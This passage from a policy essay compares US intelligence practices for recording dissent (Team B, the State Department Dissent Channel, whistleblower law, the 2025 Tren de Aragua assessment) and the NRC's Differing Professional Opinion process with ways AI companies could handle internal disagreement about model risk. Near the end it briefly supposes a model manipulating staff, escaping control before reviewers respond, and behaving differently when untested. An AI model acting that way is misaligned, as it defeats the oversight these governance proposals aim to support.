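In 1976 the United States tried a more ambitious form of assigned opposition. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers, believed that official estimates understated the Soviet threat. It proposed that outsiders study the same secret information and reach their own conclusions. Director of Central Intelligence William Colby had resisted the idea, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed to it.

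Three outside panels competed with the government's analysts. One examined the accuracy of Soviet missiles and another examined Soviet defences against low-flying aircraft. These two technical reviews caused little public argument. The third panel, which became known as Team B, examined Soviet strategic aims. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian, led it, and the organisers deliberately chose members who took a darker view of Soviet intentions than the official estimates did.

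Team B argued that American analysts wrongly assumed Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war the way Americans did. It concluded that the Soviet Union was seeking superiority and preparing to fight and win a nuclear war. Defenders of the exercise think this was a valuable correction, because Soviet military planning did take fighting a nuclear war seriously and earlier estimates had understated how fast the Soviet missile force would grow.

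Several of the team's factual claims were badly wrong. It thought the Soviet Union might have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, when the real number was less than half that. It also treated a lack of evidence as possible support for a claim. It found no evidence that the Soviet navy had deployed a new way of detecting submarines without using sound, but suggested that this might mean the navy had deployed one secretly.

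The official estimate that year was gloomier than earlier ones. People still disagree about whether Team B caused this or the government's analysts were already moving that way. Parts of the argument leaked to the press around the time of the 1976 presidential transition, and critics of arms control used them. In 1978 a Senate committee criticised the decision to choose Team B's members from only one side of the debate. Curlee gives the Soviet estimates of the 1970s as an example of indirect politicisation, in which leaders make clear what answer they want without ordering anyone to give it.

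A CIA review in 1989 found that the official estimates from 1974 to 1986 had also been wrong, overestimating how quickly the Soviet Union would modernise its strategic forces. Team B could only argue that the official estimates understated the threat. If the organisers had also set up a panel that thought the estimates too alarming, it might have caught this error.

### Disagreeing with a policy

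An American diplomat who accepts every intelligence judgement about a country but thinks the policy towards it is a mistake can use the State Department's Dissent Channel. The department created it in 1971, during the Vietnam War. Directive 203 doesn't cover this kind of objection, since it is not about analysis.

The State Department's Dissent Channel carries dissenting or alternative views on important foreign policy questions to the department's leaders. Under the channel's long-standing rules, the Policy Planning Staff, which advises the secretary of state, acknowledges a message within two working days and normally replies on the substance within 30 to 60 working days. The rules forbid reprisals. The channel does not accept personnel complaints or allegations of wrongdoing, which have their own procedures.

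A guaranteed reply is valuable to someone whose managers have stopped listening, but it does not oblige them to change course. In April 1971, twenty American officials in Dhaka protested their government's silence about mass killings by the Pakistani army. Archer Blood, the consul general, supported them. President Richard Nixon's administration kept its policy and recalled Blood from his post. In July 2021, about two dozen officials at the American embassy in Kabul warned that the Afghan government might collapse soon after American troops left. Secretary of State Antony Blinken read their message and replied, but the Taliban took Kabul a month later.

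### Reporting an "urgent concern"

Intelligence whistleblower law deals with misconduct and serious failures. The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 lets intelligence employees take classified information about an "urgent concern" to Congress. An urgent concern can be a serious or flagrant problem, abuse or breach of law in running an intelligence activity. It can also be a false statement to Congress about an important fact, or a reprisal against someone who reported such a concern. The definition excludes differences of opinion on public policy.

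An employee normally goes first to an inspector general, an internal watchdog, who has 14 days to decide whether the complaint appears credible. If it does, the inspector general sends it to the head of the agency or the director of national intelligence, who has seven days to pass it to the congressional intelligence committees. This procedure is more formal than taking a concern to an ombuds because Congress may have to investigate and the complaint may contain secrets.

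The exclusion concerns policy, so it doesn't directly rule out a disagreement about analysis. But an analyst who thinks a coup is "unlikely" when the official estimate calls it "likely" would have trouble describing that disagreement as a flagrant problem. She would have a much better case if a manager had ordered her to delete evidence or had falsely told Congress that all the agencies agreed.

| What is the complaint? | Where can it go? | What should happen next? |
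|---|---|---|
| An agency thinks a joint judgement is wrong | Into the estimate, under the agency's name | Readers see both views |
| An analyst thinks someone distorted an assessment | Her agency's own procedure, then the ODNI ombuds | Advice, arbitration or an inquiry |
| A diplomat thinks a policy is mistaken | The Dissent Channel | A written reply from the department's leaders |
| An employee knows of serious wrongdoing | An inspector general | If credible, the complaint goes to Congress |

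People can disagree about which route applies to a complaint. In 2019 an inspector general found that a complaint about President Donald Trump's dealings with Ukraine was an "urgent concern". The Justice Department advised that it was not, because the complaint did not involve an intelligence activity under the authority of the director of national intelligence. The acting director at first withheld the complaint from Congress. Congress has since given inspectors general the authority to decide what counts as an urgent concern.

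Whistleblowers can also still lose the security clearance they need for their job. Curlee notes that someone who loses a clearance in retaliation can appeal to a panel, but the head of the agency can ignore its findings. She wants Congress to make the findings binding.

### The 2025 assessment of a Venezuelan gang

In January 2025, days after Trump returned to office, his adviser Stephen Miller asked whether the Venezuelan government was directing the gang Tren de Aragua. Curlee, who then worked at the White House, says she passed the question to the National Intelligence Council. The answer mattered because Trump wanted to deport suspected members under the Alien Enemies Act of 1798, which applies in a declared war or when a foreign government invades or attacks American territory.

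The council answered in February that the Venezuelan government was not in control of the gang. Trump invoked the Act anyway on March 15, and The New York Times reported the council's finding five days later. On March 24 Joe Kent, acting chief of staff to Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, told the council's chair by email to "rethink" the assessment. In another email, Kent wrote that it needed rewriting "so this document is not used against the DNI or POTUS", meaning Gabbard or the president. A spokesperson for Gabbard's office called the newspaper's account of the emails false and fabricated.

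CSIS offers the innocent explanation that Kent wanted the council to consider new interviews with detained migrants. That would have been a normal request, but it does not explain an email about protecting the president. The FBI's dissent also cited reporting "as of February 2024", about a year before the first assessment. Unless that date is a mistake, at least some of the important evidence was not new.

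The National Intelligence Council finished a second version of its assessment of the Venezuelan gang Tren de Aragua on April 7, 2025, and kept the main conclusion of the first. *Venezuela* (2025) described the gang as a loose collection of local cells, some of which used its name without any direct tie to its leaders. It judged that the Venezuelan government "probably does not have a policy of cooperating" with the gang and was not directing its movement to the United States.

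The FBI recorded a partial dissent. *Intelligence Memo Undercuts Trump’s Immigration Argument*, by FactCheck.org, reports that FBI analysts agreed with the overall assessment but thought some Venezuelan officials were helping gang members migrate to the United States and using members as proxies there and in four South American countries. The FBI had already written a similar memo a month before the assessment answering Miller's question was finished, according to the Miami Herald's *Venezuela weaponized Tren de Aragua gang to hurt the U.S*.

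The dispute was largely about how far to trust people in custody. The FBI was close to the interviews and found the accounts credible. Most other agencies thought the migrants might be lying to shift blame or earn lighter punishment, and could not confirm that some sources had access to what they described. An ODNI official told FactCheck.org that the FBI's information was better because the bureau investigated the gang inside the United States, while other agencies had devoted few resources to the gang.

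The council handled this disagreement well on paper. It named the FBI, explained in half a page how analysts had weighed law enforcement sources, and listed signs that would change its judgement, such as transfers of weapons. A reader who trusted the interviews more than the council did could see where to disagree.

### The removals and the government's reasons

ODNI released a redacted copy of the assessment on May 5 after a public records request. About a week later, Gabbard removed the council's acting chair, Mike Collins, and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof, who each had more than 25 years' experience in intelligence.

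Her office gave several reasons for the firings. AP's *Gabbard fires 2 top intelligence officials* reports that the office first accused them of opposing Trump but offered no examples. Officials also cited whistleblower complaints that Collins had deliberately undermined the president's agenda, according to the Washington Examiner's *Gabbard purges ‘Biden holdovers’ on National Intelligence Council*. ODNI's later *Fact Sheet* says Gabbard removed the council's former leaders for leaking classified information to reporters, but it also gives no details.

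These reasons could all be true, and leaking would justify dismissal. A new administration may also want its own people in senior posts. But Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, argued that without evidence, staff could only conclude that their jobs depended on giving the president the analysis he wanted. CSIS found the accusation that the two had politicised intelligence "extremely difficult to believe".

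The dissent recorded in 2025 supported the administration's policy, while the 2002 dissent had contradicted the case for one. The officials who lost their jobs in 2025 were responsible for the majority view. Trump cited a separate FBI assessment in an April speech, and the ODNI official's defence of the FBI gave the administration a reason to prefer the minority view.

Leaders can use an honest record of disagreement selectively. Just Security's *Unpacking the National Intelligence Council's Memo on Russian Bounty Operation* raised this worry in 2020, when the council wrote about reports that Russia had paid the Taliban to kill American soldiers. Officials who did not want to act could truthfully cite one agency's disagreement or gaps in the evidence, even if the overall conclusion was fairly firm. It is still better to include the dissent, because the minority might be right, and to explain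 how strong each side's evidence is, as the council did for the FBI's interviews.

### The position in 2026

In February 2026 the CIA retracted or revised 19 older reports. The agency said it was removing bias and restoring objectivity, according to The Contrarian's *When Intelligence Judgments Become the Problem*. The advisory board that flagged the reports is the successor to the one that proposed Team B. The article, by a former senior intelligence officer, found clear judgements and proper sourcing in the three reports that the CIA published in redacted form.

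Some of the administration's criticisms of earlier work have been valid. Curlee, who is generally very critical of the administration, accepts that a CIA review found real problems with an assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 election. The assessment had a compressed timetable, and leaders had included the Steele dossier, a collection of unverified claims about Trump, over the dissent of senior analysts. But she argues that the government could have corrected such faults without criminal investigations or public attacks on the people involved.

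A feud between the CIA and ODNI has also weakened the process that records dissent. Daily Sabah's *Intelligence feud erupts between CIA, ODNI* reports that the CIA accused a task force Gabbard set up of bypassing the normal rules for sharing and declassifying intelligence, while ODNI officials accused the CIA of blocking the group's access. In 2025 the CIA stopped co-writing assessments with the National Intelligence Council, which had relied heavily on CIA analysts for subjects such as Iran and Russia.

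When agencies write separately, a policymaker may read one agency's report and never learn that another disagrees. The Straits Times' *‘Little lily pads’* quotes Morgan Muir, a former senior intelligence official, as saying that "everybody can pick their own lily pad to listen to". Five current and former officials said none of the council's assessments had focused on the war in Iran. A CIA spokesperson replied that the agency "participates fully" in the council's work, and an ODNI official said the number of assessments was close to its historical level.

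About 20 of the council's staff had also left or been forced out by July 2026, including senior officers responsible for Russia, China and Europe, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Two former officials and one current official told Reuters that some analysts now avoid writing assessments that contradict the White House, for fear of retaliation. Three anonymous sources cannot establish how common this is. Self-censorship is also hard to detect from outside, because an analyst who leaves out her objection appears to agree.

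Some signs of repair have appeared since Gabbard left in June. Jay Clayton, who became director in August, has resumed briefings to Congress on threats to elections, and a US official told Reuters that Clayton recognises the council's value. The CIA has begun to co-write some of the council's assessments again, according to Drudge Retort's *US Intelligence Sharing Has Fractured Under Trump*. Curlee thinks new laws are also needed, because a director can rewrite Directive 203 or use it as a pretext for withdrawing unwelcome reports. She proposes that Congress require a written reason for any withdrawal or major revision, notice to the intelligence committees, and the preservation of any dissent.

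## Which intelligence norms carry over to AI companies

Intelligence analysts usually judge other countries' weapons and plans, while AI developers judge products they built and hope to sell. An analyst who estimates the size of a foreign missile force earns the same salary whatever number she writes, but an AI evaluator may own shares in the company that lose value if she reports that a model is too dangerous to release. Some of the analysts' practices would still work in a company because they require little more than clear language and a deadline, but others depend on laws and institutions that no company can create by itself.

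### Recorded dissents

An American intelligence agency can record its dissent in a joint estimate with little risk of a lawsuit, because estimates are usually classified and people can rarely sue the government over its policy judgements.

A company has no such protection. Suppose a security engineer writes a memo warning that a misuse filter will not stop professional criminals. The company releases the model, and criminals later use it to shut down a hospital's computers. If the hospital sues, its lawyers can demand the company's internal documents, and the memo may help them show that executives knew of the danger. Copying a lawyer on the memo would not normally keep it out of court. Company lawyers therefore have a reason to prefer that staff raise doubts in conversation, which leaves no record for the board either.

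A written dissent can also help the company. If executives answered the engineer, tested the filter against professionals and found that it held, the written record would show that they took care. The most damaging document is a warning that nobody answered, so a company that records dissents should attach a reply to each one.

Legislators could reduce the legal risk further. A 2005 American law keeps many of the reports hospitals send to patient safety organisations out of court, so that staff can describe mistakes candidly. A similar rule for AI could protect a dissenter's analysis while leaving the underlying test results available to people who sue. But it might still hide the best evidence that a company had ignored a warning.

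Intelligence agencies also do less for individual dissenters than their footnotes suggest. Grossman, a former Defense Intelligence Agency briefer, writes in *Giving Intelligence Analysts Their Voices Back* (2016) that analysts often have to fight their own managers to get a dissent into a report, and that most give up. Grossman proposed letting analysts send policymakers signed articles that no colleague had edited. They would do this only as a last resort, perhaps a limited number of times a year, and could not recommend policies.

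Critics could object that policymakers would pick whichever article suited them, or that analysts with strong ideological views would use the articles to get attention. Grossman replies that policymakers already pick and choose, and that signatures and annual limits would discourage abuse. Executives who want to launch a model would be similarly tempted to quote the one engineer who isn't worried. But an AI company has far fewer assessors than the intelligence agencies have analysts, so it could print every signed dissent beside the main assessment and let the board compare them.

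The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses and inspects American reactors, already tells its decision-makers about individual objections. In a paper asking the commissioners to approve changes to reactor inspections, its staff disclosed a formal objection to part of the plan and said they had considered it. A risk report could include a similar statement, preferably with the objection itself.

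### Stated confidence

A company could immediately start stating likelihood and confidence separately. The evaluator whose colleagues stopped each network attack after two hours might persuade them to write: "We think the chance that the model can do this is about 5%. We have low confidence in that figure because we stopped most attempts early." Readers would then know to question the early stopping, even if the figure stayed the same.

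The intelligence agencies' scale would need changing, though. Its lowest band, "almost no chance", covers probabilities from 1% to 5%. That label is reasonable for an unlikely coup, but those probabilities would be alarming for a catastrophe. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, notes that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires reactor designs to show that large core meltdowns are expected less than once every 10,000 years. An AI company would need separate terms for one in 100, one in 1,000 and one in 10,000, and would have to admit when its evidence could not distinguish between them.

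Companies also have a commercial reason to keep their language vague, because nobody can prove that a "low" risk was really "medium". Government analysts feel a similar temptation, and ODNI checks hundreds of their reports a year. An outside evaluator could check a sample of a company's assessments in the same way.

### Assigned opposition and sincere dissent

Psychologists have tested whether an assigned devil's advocate is as useful as someone who really disagrees. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes an experiment in which participants discussed how much compensation to award in a legal case. The researchers had written the other group members' arguments in advance. Each participant learned that two members shared her preference for a low award. A third either also agreed or argued for a high award. When the third member disagreed, participants learned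 either that this was the member's true opinion or that the experimenter had asked the member to play devil's advocate.

B made the same arguments in both cases, so any difference in the participants' thinking came from whether they believed B meant them. Afterwards, participants listed their thoughts, and the researchers counted how many were original and how many paraphrased someone else.

*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) describes an earlier study in which devil's advocates mostly prompted people to find more support for what they already believed, whereas sincere dissent encouraged them to reconsider. But participants in that study did not know what the devil's advocate really thought, which might explain the result.

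The 2001 experiment therefore compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate. One was known to agree with the position she had been assigned, one was known to disagree with it, and the third's opinion was unknown. This time the researchers measured the number and quality of the solutions that people produced. The sincere dissenter did better than all three, including the advocate who believed her own argument but was known to have been assigned it.

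In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Charlan Nemeth suggested that this is because people can't argue properly with someone who is only pretending. She also said that a majority's power comes from being unanimous, so one sincere dissenter can free others to speak even if the dissenter is wrong.

Assigned opposition may still be better than none, and the method matters. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complicated planning task. Some used a devil's advocate, and others used dialectical inquiry, in which a group debates a plan against an alternative built on opposing assumptions. The groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions but took longer to finish their plans. The experiment had no sincere dissenters,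 so it does not contradict Nemeth's findings.

Other psychologists have studied tasks in which each member of a group holds different information and only the combined information reveals the best choice. AI assessments are often like this, since a biologist may know how a test went while a security engineer knows which filters work. In 1985 Garold Stasser and William Titus found that disagreement did not help groups with such a task. Some later experiments found a benefit, but the dissenter in them had all the information, so her knowledge may have mattered more than her disagreement. Researchers later compared 135 groups of three in which dissenters did not have that advantage. Groups that began divided found the best answer more often than groups that began in agreement, even if nobody had favoured it at first.

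Participants in these experiments had no careers to protect. At a company, a sincere dissenter may keep quiet unless her manager makes disagreement part of her job, so assigning her to dissent can help even if it makes her a little less persuasive. The company could ask who already disagrees with a draft and give that person a week, and access to the model, to write the opposing case. It should look for someone who thinks the draft too alarming as well as someone who thinks it too reassuring, to avoid repeating the mistake of Team B, whose critics all leaned the same way. If nobody disagrees, a devil's advocate with access to the model can at least look for new evidence.

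### Separating assessors from decision-makers

American intelligence agencies have some role in policy, since the CIA also runs covert operations, but they do not earn money when a president accepts an estimate. At an AI company, the chief executive employs the assessors, decides whether to release a model, and has to justify any delay to investors.

The assessors often have a financial interest too. Suppose an evaluator holds $4 million of shares, and finding a serious problem would cause a three-month delay that lowers their value by 3%. She would lose $120,000 on paper. Even if she is honest, she may spend longer looking for mistakes in a worrying result than in a reassuring one.

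Large American banks have faced a similar conflict. Federal rules require their chief risk officers to report to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee, and to be paid in a way that is consistent with assessing risks objectively. An AI company could adopt the same arrangement and let only the board dismiss its head of risk assessment. It could also pay assessors more in cash and less in shares, although some might leave for a team with better prospects.

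Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a stronger separation for a hypothetical project in which the US government takes over development of artificial general intelligence (AGI). One team would manage the risks, and another would estimate the probability of a catastrophe at each stage. A board of technical experts, with authority from Congress, would have to approve each new stage by a supermajority. In a private company, directors also have a duty to investors, so a board vote would be a weaker safeguard.

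Too much distance would cause other problems. Robert Gates worried that isolated analysts would write reports nobody needed, and isolated AI assessors might not hear about a quirk that every engineer on the training team knows about. It makes more sense to give assessors separate managers and pay arrangements than to keep them away from the engineers.

### Rival assessing bodies

The State Department's intelligence bureau could reject the CIA's view of Iraq's nuclear programme because it had its own staff, saw much of the same evidence and did not need the CIA's permission to disagree. No second agency sees the same evidence as the developer about an unreleased AI model. A company can set up a second internal team, but both teams will have the same chief executive and probably own shares in the company.

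Competing AI companies have the expertise to review each other's models but are poorly suited to the role. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's publicly available models in 2025, which gave each company a second opinion. But neither would want to show the other an unreleased design, and each could benefit if its rival had to delay a product.

Outside evaluators such as METR come closer, although their access depends on the company. Charnock and colleagues suggest involving several evaluation organisations when a review needs more expertise than a single organisation has. A company could go further by giving two organisations the same evidence before a major release and publishing both conclusions in the system card. If only one saw the monitoring records, nobody could tell whether they disagreed about the danger or had seen different evidence.

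There may not be enough qualified evaluators to do this for every model, and each additional team increases the risk of a leak. Two evaluators may also be less independent than they look. The State Department's analysts, for example, relied on the Energy Department for their view of the aluminium tubes. A government body with a legal right to the evidence would be the closest match to a rival agency, because a developer could not exclude it after an unwelcome finding.

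### An ombudsman

An analytic ombuds is most useful when an evaluator is under pressure, rather than when people disagree about the evidence. An evaluator whose manager keeps asking her to soften a sentence may want confidential advice long before she is ready to file a complaint. Universities and some large companies already employ ombuds for this kind of problem.

Job security is harder to carry over. Most career civil servants can appeal a dismissal, although CIA officers have much weaker rights and the removals of 2025 showed that senior analysts are also vulnerable. Most employees of American companies have no general right to appeal, and someone with unvested shares could lose millions of dollars. The ombuds would usually be an employee with the same worries. A company could avoid this by having its board appoint an outsider for a fixed term, with no shares and no other work for the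 company. The ombuds would also need permission to report a pattern of complaints to the board without naming anyone. Otherwise, she might hear the same story from five evaluators and be unable to warn the directors.

### A dissent channel with a guaranteed reply

*Stifling Dissent* (Van Schooten and Schwellenbach, 2020), a study for the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, covers formal dissent channels at six US government agencies. Some channels only report a dissent to leaders. Others, mostly at agencies whose disagreements are technical, try to resolve the dispute by investigating it and reaching a conclusion.

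The State Department's Dissent Channel is mainly a way to report disagreement. When the department issued its first instructions in November 1971, the head of an internal discussion group objected that nobody had to act on the messages, according to the American Foreign Service Association's *The State Department Dissent Channel*. The following April, the department made its Policy Planning Staff responsible for handling them. By 1998 its rules promised "serious, high-level review and response". But the Congressional Research Service (2017) found that the few messages that have become public suggest dissent messages may rarely change policy. Messages that did have an effect may have stayed secret.

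A company could easily copy the guaranteed reply, because it requires no special institution. The NRC's Differing Professional Opinion procedure is a better model for the substance, because it deals with technical disagreements and does not require anyone to allege misconduct.

Under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Differing Professional Opinion Program* (2023), an employee who disagrees with an established position normally discusses the disagreement with managers first. She then files a form explaining her opinion, what could happen if the agency rejects it, and how urgent the matter is. She can also nominate experts to review her opinion.

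The NRC normally appoints a panel of three, including one of the employee's nominees if she has named any. The chair is usually a senior manager from another office and can never be her supervisor or her supervisor's boss. Where possible, the panel excludes people who helped write the disputed position. The panel and the employee agree on a summary of the issues so that the review addresses the concerns she raised. The panel should not consider her qualifications or possible motives.

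The panel's report is only advice. A senior official, normally the head of the office that produced the disputed position, makes the decision and must send the dissenter the reasons in writing. The dissenter can appeal to the agency's top manager or, for some offices, to the commissioners. Meanwhile, she has to carry out any work the decision requires, even if she still thinks the decision is wrong.

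The procedure excludes allegations of misconduct, which go to the inspector general, and draft positions. Staff can object to a draft through a separate non-concurrence process. An AI company would need both procedures, since dissent about a release is most useful before the company decides.

### How well the nuclear procedure works

Slowness has been a serious weakness. The 2023 rules allowed 135 business days (27 weeks) for a decision and another 77 business days for an appeal. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks after announcing that it might have Critical capability. In June 2025 the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025) brought together former NRC commissioners, senior leaders and staff to discuss the agency's culture, including how to improve its procedures for dissent.

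The NRC has since set a much faster timetable. *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (Nuclear News, 2026) reports that the agency now aims to finish a Differing Professional Opinion in 11 to 21 business days. The agency ranks cases by importance for safety, checks whether it has already answered the same question, and frees reviewers from other work. Mike King, its executive director for operations, said many past cases had not been very important for safety.

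In two trials with objections to drafts, the NRC finished its reviews in an average of 7.5 business days, compared with 59 previously. Two cases are too few to show whether the faster reviews are as thorough. The ranking could also cause disputes over how important a problem is. An AI company could reduce this risk by letting the dissenter appeal the ranking before the review starts.

Fear of reprisals has been harder to fix. Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014) describes a survey of staff who had filed formal objections. About three quarters reported poor performance reviews afterwards, 63% felt excluded from work, and 25% thought they had missed a promotion. Only 32% said the agency had fully considered their views before deciding. People with bad experiences may have been more likely to answer, but the inspector general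 confirmed several claims about performance reviews.

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture* cites surveys in which only 15% of NRC staff would have used the Differing Professional Opinion procedure to raise a safety concern. The group campaigns for stricter nuclear safety, and some staff may have preferred another route. Still, the NRC's differing views programme handles about ten cases a year or fewer, so an AI company that opened a similar channel probably would not be overwhelmed by dissents and should worry more about the objections it never receives.

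The Federal Reserve had similar trouble. Van Schooten and Schwellenbach report that a review after the financial crisis advised the New York Fed to create a formal channel for concerns about the whole financial system. Staff had seen problems before the crisis but were afraid to contradict their superiors. In a 2013 survey, only a third of Federal Reserve employees thought it was safe to speak up and challenge things constructively.

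### A dissent channel for AGI

Hastings-Woodhouse models the dissent channel in the government AGI project she describes mainly on the NRC procedure. Technical staff and contractors could use it, and members of an internal audit team could sit on the panels. A surrogate would represent a dissenter who wanted to stay anonymous. The channel would have to resolve the dispute, and the dissenter could appeal if the panel had not dealt with the concern.

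A surrogate would offer limited protection in a small team, because colleagues could probably guess who had complained. Legal protection for the complainant is also uncertain, since the government office that handles federal whistleblower complaints has called protection for using dissent channels "untested".

When a danger is immediate, the proposal goes further by letting any member of the technical staff halt a training run through a designated colleague, who would have no contact with the model in case it tried to manipulate them. The person who stopped the run might have to justify the halt to the audit and risk teams within an hour, and to the board a few hours later if those teams found the threat credible. Longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people. Hastings-Woodhouse compares this with Toyota's factories, where any worker on the production line can pull a cord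 to stop it.

Giving employees the authority to interrupt training immediately creates a risk of sabotage, because one of them might be working for a foreign government or want to stop AGI altogether. The project could instead let staff request a pause and have the audit or risk team review the request quickly. But a model might escape control before the team responded, so Hastings-Woodhouse considers immediate authority the more cautious choice and relies on senior approval to keep false alarms short.

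A private company could use most of this design, but its panel would need at least one outsider. The NRC's reviewers do not profit when it licenses a reactor, while everyone on an AI company's internal panel might own its shares. In the network attack case, the evaluator could nominate an outside expert, the head of testing could choose a colleague who had not worked on the test, and a director could appoint the chair. The panel could repeat the attempts with a longer limit and reply within two weeks. If the company needed to release the model sooner, the chief executive would have to explain to the board why the release could not wait.

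### Cleared recipients for secrets

Intelligence employees can take classified information to inspectors general and congressional committees authorized to receive it. Trade secrets have no equivalent system. An employee of an AI company may be able to show a government lawyer evidence of a crime, but there is no official list of people she can tell about a training method that is legal yet dangerous.

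AI companies can be inspected despite their trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues point to on-site inspections in nuclear power, banking, meat production and drug manufacturing. Federal employees who leak trade secrets they learn through their work can go to prison. Congress could give AI inspectors similar confidentiality duties and require companies to let staff speak to the inspectors.

Hastings-Woodhouse also suggests considering legal protection for staff who reasonably believe that a disclosure would reduce the chance of a catastrophe. She worries that staff would struggle to prove a "substantial and specific danger" when experts disagree so much about AI. A reasonable-belief standard would protect some people who turned out to be wrong, which is easier to accept if they told a trained inspector than if they posted the secret online.

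Until such a law exists, a company could name a few outside evaluators and directors and let any employee tell them about any safety concern without asking permission. It would have to promise not to investigate who had spoken to them. The company could still withdraw the arrangement, and employees would have only a contract to rely on. If the evaluators, like METR's team at Anthropic, could not see model designs, employees would also need someone else to tell about design concerns.

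### Where a company can do better

AI companies can often repeat the test behind a disputed assessment, which intelligence agencies can't do with an event such as a coup. Suppose one team thinks a model breaks into a certain kind of network in 5% of attempts, and a dissenter thinks it succeeds in 30%. They could agree to run 20 new attempts. Four or more successes would occur less than 2% of the time if the team was right, but about 89% of the time if the dissenter was. Running them might take a morning and settle an argument that would otherwise last for months, but it would not settle whether the model behaves differently when nobody is testing it, or whether a 5% success rate is too high.

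Companies can also correct some mistakes quickly. Anthropic started monitoring its subagents less than a day after METR pointed out the gap, whereas the CIA didn't review the errors in its 1974 to 1986 Soviet estimates until 1989. A developer can restrict a model on its own servers after release, so a dissenter who is overruled at first may still persuade the company before anyone is harmed. The developer can't do this with a model whose files the public can download.

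Finally, AI staff can move to a rival. A CIA analyst who distrusts her managers can hardly take her secret evidence to a rival employer, but California generally does not let companies forbid employees from joining a competitor. Jan Leike left OpenAI and continued his safety work at Anthropic. The threat of losing such people gives executives a reason to listen, particularly when few others can do the job. That threat helps less if the dissenter objects to the whole industry's pace, or if leaving would cost her most of her shares.

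| Norm | Does it transfer? | What a company would need |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Transfers | Separate terms for probabilities below 1% |
| A guaranteed reply to dissent | Transfers | A deadline before the release and written reasons |
| Recorded dissents | Transfers with changes | An answer to each dissent, and perhaps limited legal protection |
| Assigned opposition | Transfers with changes | People who sincerely disagree, in both directions |
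| Separation of assessors from decision-makers | Transfers with changes | Assessors who report to the board and depend less on shares |
| An ombudsman | Transfers with changes | An outsider whom only the board can remove |
| The NRC's expert panel | Transfers with changes | An outside member and a decision within weeks |
| Rival assessing bodies | Does not transfer | Outside evaluators as a partial substitute, or a public body with a legal right to the evidence |
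| Cleared recipients for secrets | Does not transfer | A new law, with named evaluators and directors as a temporary substitute |
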